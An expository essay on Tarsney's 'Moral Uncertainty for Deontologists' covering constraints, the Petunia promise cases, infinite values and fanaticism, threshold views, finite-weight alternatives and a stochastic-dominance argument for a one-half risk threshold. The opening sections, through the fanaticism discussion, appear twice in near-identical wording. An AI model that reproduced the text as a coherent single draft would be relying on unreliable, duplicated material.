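# Christian Tarsney's "Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists"

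## How to act when unsure whether a duty applies: the debate before 2018

*Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, published by Christian Tarsney in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* in 2018, is about people who accept moral prohibitions but cannot tell whether a particular act would break one. Tarsney concludes that a weak principle of rational choice gives such people a probability threshold for acceptable moral risk, and that this threshold is one half in the simplest case.

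These prohibitions belong to deontological ethics, which philosophers usually define by contrast with consequentialism. Consequentialists judge acts by the value of their outcomes, whereas deontologists think an act can be wrong even if it has the best outcome. Tarsney builds a definition around one feature of deontological theories, the constraint. A constraint is a prohibition (or a requirement) on a type of act that does not lapse merely because every alternative has worse consequences. One test is whether a person should tell a lie now if that is the only way to prevent several equally bad lies later. A consequentialist who thinks lies are bad in themselves will say yes, because it reduces the total number of lies, while someone who accepts a constraint against lying will say no.

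Absolutism is the view that some constraints hold whatever the consequences. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Michael Huemer gives as examples Immanuel Kant on keeping promises and Elizabeth Anscombe on knowingly punishing the innocent. He also cites, less confidently, Robert Nozick on rights against coercion. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch wrote in 2008 that hardly any secular deontologists are absolutists. In reply, Tarsney cites a longer list that Huemer compiled. Tarsney focuses on absolutists anyway, partly because their commitments are easier to state.

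### Two promises to Petunia

Much of the debate about constraints assumes perfect information. In the standard trolley problem, everyone knows that one person will die if the trolley turns and five if it does not. Outcomes in ordinary life are less certain, and Tarsney gives two cases to illustrate this.

In *Possible Promise*, someone unexpectedly gets tickets to this afternoon's Big Game, then half remembers promising to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house at the same time. The ticket-holder can't reach Petunia and has to choose now between going to the game, which risks breaking a promise, and going to Petunia's house, which is morally safe but means missing the game.

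In *Dubious Promise* the ticket-holder remembers the exchange well enough. A week ago Petunia sent a text message asking for help with the painting, and the ticket-holder texted back a yes from a hospital bed, after a minor operation and under the influence of a strong narcotic painkiller. Petunia knew nothing about the hospital. What remains unclear is whether a yes from someone in that state is binding. (Readers who feel no doubt about it, Tarsney suggests, should adjust the strength of the painkillers.)

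The uncertainty in *Possible Promise* is empirical, so a recording of the conversation would resolve it. A recording would not help in *Dubious Promise*, because the ticket-holder already knows about the words, the drug and Petunia's expectations. This uncertainty is purely moral, meaning that it concerns moral principles and would remain even if one knew all the empirical facts. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord give a simpler example. Alice has £20 and knows exactly what it could buy, either a pleasant meal out or bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She does not know whether she may have the meal, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

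Some philosophers think that uncertainty like Alice's has no bearing on how she should act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* attributes versions of this view to Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and the person's beliefs about non-moral matters. Weatherson objects that anyone guided by beliefs about rightness as such has a kind of fetish, and cares too little about the friend or the promise. Harman argues that if moral beliefs affected what people ought to do, ignorance of basic morality would be an excuse, which she denies. The usual reply is that people have no direct access to the true principles but still have to decide what to do. Tarsney adds that the two Petunia cases look too similar for a theory to treat them as fundamentally different.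 This is some reason to reject the view, but a reader who already agrees with Harman will think the resemblance superficial.

### What the ticket-holder ought to do

"Ought" has two senses here. What someone objectively ought to do depends on the facts, while what they subjectively ought to do depends on their uncertain beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the distinction with a case from Frank Jackson, in which a doctor, Jill, is treating a patient for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, and Jill cannot tell which is which. She objectively ought to prescribe the cure, whichever drug that is, but she subjectively ought to prescribe A, even though it is the only drug she knows is not the objectively best choice.

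Jackson's case also shows that one should not always do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. Jill has to consider how much is at stake as well as how likely each result is. Philosophers measure likelihood either by her credence, which is her degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1, or by the probability that her evidence supports. Tarsney is neutral between the two. They measure the stakes by choiceworthiness, the combined strength of all the objective reasons for choosing an option.

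For the ticket-holder, three rules suggest themselves, and nearly everyone in the debate rejects all of them.

Under a rule that tolerates no risk of wrongdoing, one could go to the game only if certain that no binding promise exists. Huemer notes that any act has some probability of breaking a promise the agent made long ago and has since forgotten, so an absolutist about promises who followed this rule would have to condemn every act. A ban on killing the innocent would similarly rule out driving a friend to the airport, since the drive carries a small risk of hitting a pedestrian. In the seventeenth century the Jansenists, a strict party among Catholic theologians, defended this rule and held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong.

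Some absolutists might hope to keep this strict rule by forbidding only intentional harm to the innocent. A bomber pilot who does not know whether civilians will die may still know that killing them is not part of the plan. Huemer raises two objections. The first, which Jackson and Michael Smith had already made, is that people are not certain of their own intentions. The second is that people can know whom they intend to harm without knowing whether that person is innocent, which is often what is in doubt.

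At the other extreme, one could go to the game as long as there is any chance that no promise binds. There is nearly always such a chance, so constraints would almost never rule anything out. The remaining suggestion is to go if and only if there was in fact no binding promise. This answers the objective question correctly, but the ticket-holder cannot follow it without knowing whether there was such a promise.

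### Infinite wrongs

Consequentialists have a standard way to find the middle ground, which is to rank options by expected choiceworthiness. They multiply each degree of choiceworthiness an option might have by its probability and add the results. Suppose that for Jill a partial cure is worth 90, a complete cure 100 and a death −100. If drug A is sure to bring a partial cure, it scores 90. Drugs B and C each score 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so Jill should choose A.

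The method also works for duties if they have finite weights. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024), Calvin Baker imagines someone who can avoid a little social awkwardness by lying, and who has a credence of one third in Kantian ethics and two thirds in utilitarianism. Suppose telling the truth is worth 10 on the Kantian view and 1 on the utilitarian view, while lying is worth −100 on the Kantian view and 2 on the utilitarian view. The expected value of telling the truth is then 4, and that of lying is −32. The method favors telling the truth, even though utilitarianism is more probable, because the two options differ much more in value on the Kantian view.

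No finite penalty seems large enough for breaking an absolute duty, because no amount of enjoyment at the game could make up for a broken promise. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele proposed in 2010 that a model of absolutism should assign minus infinity to every violation of an absolute duty and plus infinity to every fulfilment. Tarsney adopts their model but warns against reading it too literally. The infinities represent the priority of moral duty over every other kind of reason, and don't imply that Kantians avoid lying because they detect an infinite quantity of badness in it.

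Put those values into the formula and it stops discriminating. If the game itself is worth 20 and the chance of a binding promise is 0.001, the expectation of going is

0.001 × (−∞) + 0.999 × 20 = −∞.

Going when the promise is certain also has an expectation of −∞, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of breaking a promise comes out as bad as deliberately breaking one. The ticket-holder may also have promised a cousin to be at the game and forgotten. Going then has some chance of fulfilling a duty, worth +∞, and some chance of violating one, worth −∞, so its expectation contains ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. If every option might fulfil one absolute duty and might violate another, as Tarsney thinks plausible, every expectation is undefined and the method gives no guidance.

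Better mathematics solves only part of this problem. One can score each option with a pair of numbers. The first is −1 if the act violates a constraint and 0 if it does not, the second measures all lesser goods, and the second matters only when the first numbers tie. Expectations are then always defined, and a small risk is better than a large one. But an agent who follows this method must give up any amount of lesser goods for even a tiny reduction in the probability of a violation, which is only slightly less strict than tolerating no risk. Baker makes a similar point about surreal numbers. In that system, an infinite quantity minus itself is zero and half of it is less than the whole, but any ordinary fraction of it is still larger than every finite number.

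### Theories that override all the others

The same arithmetic applies to people who are not absolutists. Jacob Ross drew attention to this in 2006, and MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with a character called Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. Doug has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, which gives the lie a value of 9.99 and silence a value of 0. He has a credence of 0.01 in an absolutist theory that forbids all lies and gives them a value of minus infinity. One hundredth of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so on this reasoning Doug should keep quiet and let ten people die. The result would be the same if his credence in absolutism were one in a billion. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny probabilities of enormous or infinite value determine what to do.

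Ross replied that we could either accept the conclusion, however odd, or hold that a rational person would give such a theory no credence, or at most an infinitesimal one. MacAskill and colleagues reject both replies. Having zero credence in absolutism means being sure that no evidence could ever support it, and they can easily imagine evidence that would. For example, all of one's intellectual peers might accept the view after long reflection. Accepting the conclusion does not help either, because Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which it is absolutely wrong to let the ten die, so silence also has an expectation of minus infinity. They concede that this "simply breaks" the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which they otherwise defend.

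MacAskill and colleagues' main defence is that infinite stakes cause the same trouble in ordinary decision theory, as in Pascal's wager about heaven, and that whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it for moral theories too. Baker doubts this, because a common remedy in ordinary decision theory is to cap how much anything can be worth to a person, and someone unsure about ethics cannot impose that cap on every moral theory. Some of the theories in play, such as the utilitarian view that each additional happy life adds as much value as the last, have no cap. I think Baker would have the stronger case if this were their only defence, but they also reply that absolutism might only rank acts, without any measure of how much worse one is than another, in which case there is no infinity to multiply. Absolutism would then fall outside the expected-choiceworthiness calculation, and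 some other rule would be needed to take it into account.

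## How to act when unsure whether a duty applies: the debate before 2018

Christian Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, published in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* in 2018, is about people who accept moral prohibitions but cannot tell whether a particular act would break one. Tarsney concludes that a weak principle of rational choice gives such people a probability threshold for acceptable moral risk, and that this threshold is one half in the simplest case.

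These prohibitions belong to deontological ethics, which philosophers usually define by contrast with consequentialism. Consequentialists judge acts by the value of their outcomes, whereas deontologists think an act can be wrong even if it would bring about the best outcome. Tarsney bases a definition on one feature of deontological theories, the constraint. A constraint prohibits or requires a type of act and does not lapse merely because every alternative has worse consequences. One test for a constraint is whether a person should tell a lie now if that is the only way to prevent several equally bad lies later. A consequentialist who thinks lies are bad in themselves will say yes, because this reduces the total number of lies, while someone who accepts a constraint against lying will say no.

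Absolutism is the view that some constraints hold whatever the consequences. Michael Huemer, in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), cites Immanuel Kant on keeping promises, Elizabeth Anscombe on knowingly punishing people for crimes they did not commit and, with less confidence, Robert Nozick on rights against coercion. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch wrote in 2008 that hardly any secular deontologist is an absolutist, but Tarsney points to a longer list Huemer compiled. Tarsney focuses on absolutists anyway, partly because their commitments are easier to state.

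### Two promises to Petunia

Much of the debate about constraints assumes perfect information. In the standard trolley problem, everyone knows that one person will die if the trolley turns and five will die if it does not. People are often less certain in ordinary life, and Tarsney gives two cases to illustrate this.

In the case *Possible Promise*, someone unexpectedly gets tickets to this afternoon's Big Game, then half remembers promising to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house at the same time. The ticket-holder can't reach Petunia and has to choose now. Going to the game might break a promise, while helping Petunia is morally safe but means missing the game.

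In *Dubious Promise* the ticket-holder remembers the exchange well enough. A week ago Petunia sent a text message asking for help with the painting, and the ticket-holder texted back a yes from hospital, after a minor operation and under the influence of a strong narcotic painkiller. Petunia knew nothing about the hospital. What remains unclear is whether a yes from someone in that state is binding. (Readers who feel no doubt about it, Tarsney suggests, should adjust the strength of the painkillers.)

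The doubt in *Possible Promise* is empirical, and a recording of the conversation would resolve it. In *Dubious Promise*, the ticket-holder already knows about the words, the drug and what Petunia expects, so a recording would not help. This is purely moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about moral principles that would remain if one knew all the empirical facts. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord give a plainer example in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Alice has £20 and knows it could buy either a pleasant meal out or bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether she is morally allowed to buy the meal.

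Some philosophers think that uncertainty like Alice's has no bearing on how she should act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden among them. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and the person's beliefs about non-moral matters. Weatherson objects that anyone guided by beliefs about rightness as such has a kind of fetish, and cares too little about the things that actually matter, such as the friend. Harman argues that if moral beliefs affected what a person ought to do, ignorance of basic morality would be an excuse, which she denies. The usual reply is that the true principles are hard to find out and people must decide somehow. Tarsney adds that the two Petunia cases look too much alike for a theory to treat them as fundamentally different. His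 point has some force, although a reader who already agrees with Harman will think the resemblance superficial.

### What the ticket-holder ought to do

"Ought" has an objective sense, what one should do given the facts, and a subjective sense, what one should do given one's uncertain beliefs. The two differ in a well-known case from Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, is treating a patient for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She objectively ought to prescribe the cure, but she subjectively ought to prescribe A, even though A is the only one of the three that she knows is not the objectively best choice.

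Jackson's case is also a counterexample to the idea that one should simply do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. Jill has to consider how much is at stake as well as how likely each result is. Philosophers measure the likelihood either by her credence, which is her degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1, or by the probability that her evidence supports. Tarsney is neutral between the two. Philosophers measure the stakes by choiceworthiness, which is the combined strength of all the objective reasons for choosing an option.

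For the ticket-holder, three simple rules suggest themselves, and participants in the debate generally reject all of them.

One rule would allow the agent to go to the game only if certain that no binding promise exists. As Huemer notes, any act has some probability of breaking a promise that the agent made long ago and has since forgotten, so an absolutist about promises who tolerated no risk would have to condemn every act. If no risk were tolerated, a ban on killing the innocent would likewise forbid driving a friend to the airport, since the drive carries a small risk of hitting a pedestrian. Still, the Jansenists, a strict party among Catholic theologians in the seventeenth century, defended the rule, holding that one ought to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong.

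Some absolutists might hope to keep this strict rule by narrowing what they forbid. If the constraint covers only intentional harm to the innocent, a bomber pilot who does not know whether civilians will die may still know that he does not intend to kill them. Huemer raises two objections. The first, which Jackson and Michael Smith had already made, is that people are not certain of their own intentions. The second is that knowing one's intentions does not settle whether the person one means to harm is innocent, which is often what is in doubt.

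At the other extreme, one could go to the game so long as there is any chance that no promise binds. There nearly always is such a chance, so constraints would almost never rule anything out. The remaining suggestion is to go if and only if there was in fact no binding promise. That answers the objective question, but the ticket-holder cannot follow it because they don't know whether there was one.

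### Infinite wrongs

The standard consequentialist middle ground is to rank options by expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of each degree of choiceworthiness an option might have multiplied by its probability. Suppose that for Jill a partial cure is worth 90, a complete cure 100 and a death −100. Drug A scores 90 if a partial cure is certain. Drugs B and C each score 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so Jill should choose A.

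The method also works for duties if they have finite weights. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024), Calvin Baker imagines someone who can avoid a little social awkwardness by lying, and who has one-third credence in Kantian ethics and two-thirds in utilitarianism. Suppose telling the truth is worth 10 and lying −100 on the Kantian view, while telling the truth is worth 1 and lying 2 on the utilitarian view. Telling the truth then has an expected value of 4, and lying has an expected value of −32. The Kantian view prevails despite being less probable because much more is at stake if it is true.

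If keeping promises is an absolute duty, no amount of enjoyment at the game could make up for breaking one, so any finite penalty looks too small. In 2010, Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele proposed that a model of absolutism should assign minus infinity to every violation of an absolute duty and plus infinity to every fulfilment. Tarsney adopts their model but warns against reading it too literally. The infinities mean that moral duty outranks every other kind of reason, not that Kantians avoid lying because they detect infinite badness in it.

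With those values in the formula, it stops discriminating. If the game itself is worth 20 and the chance of a binding promise is 0.001, the expectation of going is

0.001 × (−∞) + 0.999 × 20 = −∞.

If the ticket-holder were certain of the promise, going would also have an expectation of −∞, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of breaking the promise counts as exactly as bad as breaking it deliberately. Suppose the ticket-holder may also have promised a cousin to be at the game and forgotten. Going then has some chance of fulfilling a duty, worth +∞, and some chance of violating one, worth −∞. The sum contains ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Tarsney thinks it plausible that every option might fulfil some absolute duty and might violate another. If so, every expectation is undefined and the method gives no guidance.

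Better mathematics solves only part of this problem. One can score each option with a pair of numbers. The first is −1 if the act violates a constraint and 0 if it does not. The second measures all lesser goods and matters only when the first numbers tie. Every option then has an expectation, and a small risk of violation is better than a large one. But an agent who follows this method must always reduce the probability of a violation, however slightly and whatever lesser goods are lost, which is hardly more livable than tolerating no risk. Baker makes a similar point about surreal numbers, a system in which an infinite quantity minus itself is zero and half of it is less than the whole, but any ordinary fraction of it is still larger than every finite number.

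### Theories that override all the others

The same arithmetic applies to people who are not absolutists. Jacob Ross drew attention to this in 2006, and MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with a character called Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. Doug has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, on which the lie is worth 9.99 and silence is worth 0, and a credence of 0.01 in an absolutist theory that forbids all lies. One hundredth of minus infinity is minus infinity, so by this reasoning Doug should keep quiet and let ten people die. The result is the same even if his credence in absolutism is one in a billion. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of enormous or infinite value decide what to do.

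Ross offered two replies. One was to accept the conclusion, however odd. The other was that a rational person would give an absolutist theory at most an infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both. Having zero credence in absolutism means being sure that no evidence could ever support it, and they can easily imagine some, such as all of one's intellectual peers accepting it after long reflection. They think even an infinitesimal credence is overconfident, given that Kant and Anscombe seem to have been absolutists. Accepting the conclusion does not help either, because Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which letting the ten die is absolutely wrong, so silence has an expectation of minus infinity as well. They concede that this "simply breaks" the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which they otherwise defend.

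MacAskill and colleagues' main defence is that infinite stakes cause the same trouble in ordinary decision theory, and that whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it for moral theories too. Baker doubts this. A common remedy in ordinary decision theory is to cap how much anything can be worth to a person. Someone unsure about ethics cannot impose that cap on every moral theory, because some plausible theories have none, such as the utilitarian view that each additional happy life adds as much value as the last. Baker's objection weakens the analogy, but it doesn't affect another reply from MacAskill and colleagues, which is that absolutism may only rank acts, without measuring how much worse one is than another. There would then be no infinity to multiply, and they would include absolutism through a voting procedure instead, which for a committed absolutist means giving up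 on expected value.

### The threshold view

Deontologists seem to need a rule that tolerates small risks, forbids large ones and does not multiply anything by infinity. On the threshold view, which meets these requirements, each constraint has a level *t*, strictly between 0 and 1, and one subjectively ought not to choose an option whose probability of violating the constraint is greater than *t*. On Huemer's formulation, good enough consequences can make an act permissible when that probability is below *t*. The level may differ between constraints, so a person could run a larger risk of telling a white lie than of killing someone innocent. Criminal courts do something comparable when they convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt.

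Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defended a version of the view in 2008. In 2014, Yoaav Isaacs suggested a similar view, that one may take a morally risky option only if one *knows* that it does not belong to a forbidden type. If knowledge requires a credence above some level, as many philosophers suppose, this rule also includes a threshold.

The obvious objection is that any value of the threshold *t* is arbitrary. Douglas Portmore raised it in 2016, as did Jackson and Smith in the same year, and Tarsney divides it into two parts. First, suppose the ticket-holder may go to the game with a credence of 0.27 that a promise binds, but must stay away with a credence of 0.28. It is hard to believe that an increase of 0.01 makes going forbidden when the increase from 0.26 to 0.27 made no difference. Second, even if there must be a jump somewhere, nothing seems to fix it at 0.28 rather than 0.35 or 0.02,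 and there seems to be no way to find out where it is. A legislature can pick a round number for a speed limit and defend it as a convention, but absolutists cannot defend *t* that way because they do not regard the wrongness of killing the innocent as a convention.

Jackson and Smith, and Huemer, conclude that uncertainty is fatal at least to absolutist deontology. They also rely on a separate objection about agents who run several risks at once, which applies whatever the value of *t*. The charge of arbitrariness is weaker on its own, because it shows only that a justification is missing, and an independent argument for a particular value of *t* would supply one. Tarsney tries to give such an argument for one half.

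### Giving duties finite weights

Another solution is to deny that duties have infinite weight. Suppose that killing an innocent person is wrong unless it saves at least a thousand others. One can then count a killing as −1,000 and a life saved as +1, and again compare options by their expected value. An agent may take up to a one in a thousand risk of killing an innocent person to save one life, and up to a one in a hundred risk to save ten. The acceptable risk rises with the good at stake, and each additional percentage point of risk counts equally.

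Seth Lazar is the main advocate of this approach. *In Dubious Battle* (2018), on the ethics of killing, argues that a threshold standard modelled on reasonable doubt faces "insurmountable obstacles" and that decision theory holds more promise for deontologists. Lazar explains why most fully in a later essay, *Duty and Doubt*. A defensible decision under risk has to combine a view of the stakes with a view of the odds, and Lazar proposes doing this by weighting each reason in proportion to the probability that it applies. On this account, probabilities reflect the evidence and already divide the chance of being actual among the ways the world might be, so the weight of our reasons should be divided in the same way. Any departure from proportion should rest on a reason to do with evidence, because moral considerations belong in the weight of the duty.

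This scheme keeps constraints as agent-relative reasons, which have special force for a particular person. My reason not to break my own promise can be stronger than my reason to prevent you from breaking yours, so I should not break one promise to stop two other people from breaking theirs. Lazar also changes the rule for choosing, so that people need not do what is best in expectation when it would require too great a sacrifice from them. The project also has a practical motive. Engineers already build artificial agents on decision theory, and Lazar fears that those agents will all be consequentialists unless someone develops a deontological version of the theory.

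*Duty and Doubt* gives another argument against cut-offs. A firefighter who may ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.01 can divide "the weather turns" into many precise changes of wind and temperature until each has a probability below 0.01, and then ignore them all. This is a good objection to discarding possibilities one by one, but a weaker objection to the threshold view of constraints, whose defenders can compare the total probability of a violation with *t*.

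Sceptics include Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017). One ground for doubt, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that in orthodox decision theory the value of an act in a given state of the world does not depend on how probable that state was, whereas deontologists may well think that it does. A driver who recklessly endangers a pedestrian but happens to miss has arguably still violated the pedestrian's rights, and so has not done the same thing as a driver who was never a danger. Lazar can include this difference in the weights, and holds that killing an innocent person is objectively worse the more likely it was that the victim was innocent. The calculation then works, but only by making values depend on probabilities, which the theory was supposed to keep separate.

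Tarsney sets the whole approach aside in a long footnote. Tarsney thinks absolutists cannot use it, although some later writers disagree. Tarsney also thinks that deontologists who can use it give up most of what was distinctive about deontology. They end up with a theory less appealing than either utilitarianism or Kantianism, because it sacrifices a great deal of simplicity to fit "some very dubious intuitive data". Tarsney does not argue the point at length, and Tarsney and Lazar disagree partly because they understand deontology differently. Tarsney sees the refusal to trade one violation against others as its characteristic feature. Lazar cares less about the theory's structure than about its content, namely people's rights and their special duties to friends and family, all of which can have finite weight.

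## Tarsney's argument for a threshold of one half

Comparing options by expected value requires knowing how much worse one result is than another. Tarsney offers absolutists a weaker principle, that nobody should choose an option if another available option stochastically dominates it. This principle uses only the probabilities of the results and their order from worst to best.

### Two tickets on a coin toss

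Someone is about to toss a fair coin and offers you a choice of two tickets. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, and a losing ticket pays nothing. Only the money matters. Ordinary dominance reasoning does not settle the choice, because it requires one ticket to be at least as good however the coin lands, and each ticket is better if its own side comes up. Still, nobody has a good reason to take the Heads ticket. Each ticket is certain to pay at least $0 and has a .5 chance of paying at least $1, but only the Tails ticket has any chance of paying $2.

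In general, option O stochastically dominates option P if

- for every degree of choiceworthiness *x*, O is at least as likely as P to have a choiceworthiness of *x* or more, and
- for some *x*, O is more likely than P to do so.

An option's prospect is its possible degrees of choiceworthiness together with their probabilities, and dominance is a relation between prospects. Tarsney defends the principle on the grounds that anything that can be said for a dominated option applies at least as well to the option that dominates it. For any degree of choiceworthiness, the dominating option is at least as likely as the dominated one to be at least that good, and the dominated option is at least as likely to be at least that bad.

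Jeffrey Sanford Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, traces the principle to two simpler ideas. One is ordinary dominance, and the other is that two prospects are equally good if they give the same outcomes the same probabilities. A new ticket that pays $1 on tails would be exactly as good as the Heads ticket, since each gives a .5 chance of $1. The Tails ticket pays more than the new ticket on tails and the same on heads, so it is better than the new ticket and therefore better than the Heads ticket.

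The principle is weak enough that people who disagree about how much risk to take can all accept it. Tarsney's dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), which contains an earlier draft of the paper, compares a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads with one that pays $4 if a coin lands tails twice in a row. The second has twice the expected payoff, but a cautious person may prefer the first, and the principle allows either choice because neither ticket dominates the other. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) notes that the principle holds both in standard expected utility theory and in Lara Buchak's rival theory, which allows people to give extra weight to worse outcomes.

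Most of the dispute about stochastic dominance concerns incomparable outcomes, where neither is better and they are not equally good either. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, consider someone who cannot rank being a lawyer against being a poet, even if one of the jobs pays a dollar more. One gamble gives law on heads and poetry on tails. Another gives poetry plus a dollar on heads and law plus a dollar on tails. Stochastic dominance requires a preference for the second gamble, even though, however the coin lands, this person will not prefer its outcome to the first gamble's. Francis and Gustafsson defend the requirement by arguing that the second gamble is better financially and no worse for fulfilment. Russell thinks the usual definition needs repair for some other cases with incomparable outcomes, and for some infinite rankings, but shows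 that it is sound for ordinary numerical values. Philosophers have also attacked the principle in cases where acts have no finite expected value, and Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, develops a decision theory for such cases that keeps it. Tarsney's promise cases are much simpler than most of these, since they involve only a handful of outcomes in a single ranking, so these disputes give little reason to doubt the principle there.

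### Painting or the game

Tarsney borrows his model of absolutism from *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (2010), in which Colyvan, Cox and Steele ask whether decision theory is biased towards consequentialism. They conclude that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of other ethical theories, though some versions fit less easily. Their first axiom for absolutism assigns a value of −∞ to prohibited acts, and their second assigns +∞ to obligatory ones. Everything else has a finite value. In Tarsney's example, watching the Big Game has a value of +20 and helping Petunia paint has a value of +5.

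| | Binding promise | No binding promise |
|---|---|---|
| Painting | +∞ | +5 |
| Game | −∞ | +20 |

The results, from worst to best, are breaking a promise, painting when there was no promise, going to the game when there was no promise, and keeping a promise. (Tarsney's preprint lists them in this order but mislabels it as best to worst.) The next table gives each option's chance of a result at least as good as each of the four, first when the probability of a binding promise is .5 and then when it is .49.

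| | At least −∞ | At least +5 | At least +20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting (.5) | 1 | 1 | .5 | .5 |
| Game (.5) | 1 | .5 | .5 | 0 |
| Painting (.49) | 1 | 1 | .49 | .49 |
| Game (.49) | 1 | .51 | .51 | 0 |

When the probability *p* of a promise is .5, painting does at least as well as the game in every column, so it dominates. When *p* is .49, the game has a better chance of reaching +20, so painting no longer dominates. Whether painting dominates depends only on the +20 column. Painting reaches +20 only if there is a promise, and the game reaches it only if there is none, so their chances of reaching it are *p* and 1 − *p*. Painting therefore dominates exactly when *p* is at least .5.

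We can see why by dividing each prospect into 100 equally likely parts. If the probability of a promise is .5, we can pair the 50 parts in which painting keeps the promise with the 50 in which the game is innocent fun, and the 50 in which nobody needed to paint with the 50 in which going to the game breaks the promise. Painting is better in every pair. If the probability is .49, the same pairing leaves two parts of each prospect unpaired, and in these painting brings +5 and the game brings +20.

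The calculation is the same for *Dubious Promise*, where *p* is the ticket-holder's credence that the promise is binding. It also works where expected values are undefined because each option might fulfil a duty and might violate one. Suppose there is a .5 chance of a promise to Petunia, a .1 chance of a promise to a cousin to be at the game, and no chance of both. Painting still dominates. It has a .9 chance of at least +5, against .5 for the game. Both options have a .5 chance of at least +20, and painting has a .5 chance of +∞, against .1 for the game.

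Tarsney answers the charge that any threshold is arbitrary by pointing out that between .49 and .5 the game loses its only advantage, a better chance of reaching +20. This explains both why there is a sharp change and why it comes at .5. Below .5 the principle does not require painting. The game does not dominate painting either, since only painting has any chance of +∞, so the ticket-holder may do either.

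### A team that might lose

Tarsney also considers a version in which the ticket-holder is no longer sure to enjoy the game, because the team has a one-in-three chance of losing and watching it lose is worth −10. If there is no promise, the game is now worth +20 only two times in three. Painting dominates when *p* is at least two thirds of 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is at least .4.

Tarsney does not give a general formula, but one follows from the same column of the table. Let *q* be the chance that the game will be the better outing if there is no promise. Painting then dominates when *p* ≥ *q*(1 − *p*), or

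*p* ≥ *q* / (1 + *q*).

If *q* is 1, the threshold is one half, and if *q* is two thirds, it is two fifths. For an outing with a one-in-ten chance of being marvellous, and otherwise worse than painting, the threshold is one eleventh. Raising the value of a marvellous outing from +20 to +2,000 does not change the threshold, because dominance does not depend on how far apart the results are in value.

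A threshold of one half has a precedent in Catholic moral theology. Probabiliorists held that one may perform a morally risky act only when the probability that it is wrong is below one half, a more lenient view than the Jansenists'. Tarsney concludes that an absolutist must be at least as strict as the probabiliorists when only one option is morally risky. The losing team example shows that an absolutist may have to be stricter.

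### Duties that are strong but not absolute

Tarsney's argument does not require infinite values. Suppose keeping a promise is worth +9,001 and breaking one −9,001, so that a sufficiently important reason could justify breaking it. The four results stay in the same order, so painting still dominates at .5 and above.

Someone who accepts these finite values could also maximise expected choiceworthiness, and would then be far more cautious. The expected choiceworthiness of painting is 9,001*p* + 5(1 − *p*), and that of the game is −9,001*p* + 20(1 − *p*). Painting is at least as good when 18,002*p* ≥ 15(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 15/18,017, which is about .0008. A chance of about one in 1,200 that there was a promise is therefore enough to rule out the game for this person, whereas dominance alone would permit the game at a probability of .49.

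The comparison is awkward for absolutists because they think promises matter more than this person does, yet dominance doesn't forbid them to go until the probability is about six hundred times higher. They could get a stricter rule from expected value only by using infinite values, which make the calculation break down.

### Credence split between two theories

The ticket-holder in *Dubious Promise* is unsure about one moral principle but certain of a deontological outlook in which ordinary promises bind. Many people are less certain of such an outlook. If we relabel the columns of the table, the argument also applies to someone who divides their credence between an absolutist theory and one with only finite values. One example is Doug, the character from MacAskill and colleagues who can save ten lives by lying.

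| | Absolutism is true (.01) | Utilitarianism is true (.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | +∞ | 0 |
| Lie | −∞ | +9.99 |

Silence stochastically dominates lying only if Doug's credence in absolutism is at least .5. His credence is .01, so he may tell the lie even though absolutism forbids it. But lying does not dominate silence either, because silence has a .01 chance of +∞. Lying would still not dominate if his credence were one in a billion. Stochastic dominance therefore also permits the fanatical choice of keeping quiet and letting ten people die.

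Unlike Tarsney's own cases, this extension also needs a single ranking of both theories' values. Doug must be able to rank a lie, if absolutism is true, as worse than ten deaths, if utilitarianism is true. If the two theories' values are incomparable, silence dominates only if Doug is certain of absolutism, because silence has no chance of a result that is at least as good, by utilitarian standards, as saving the ten.

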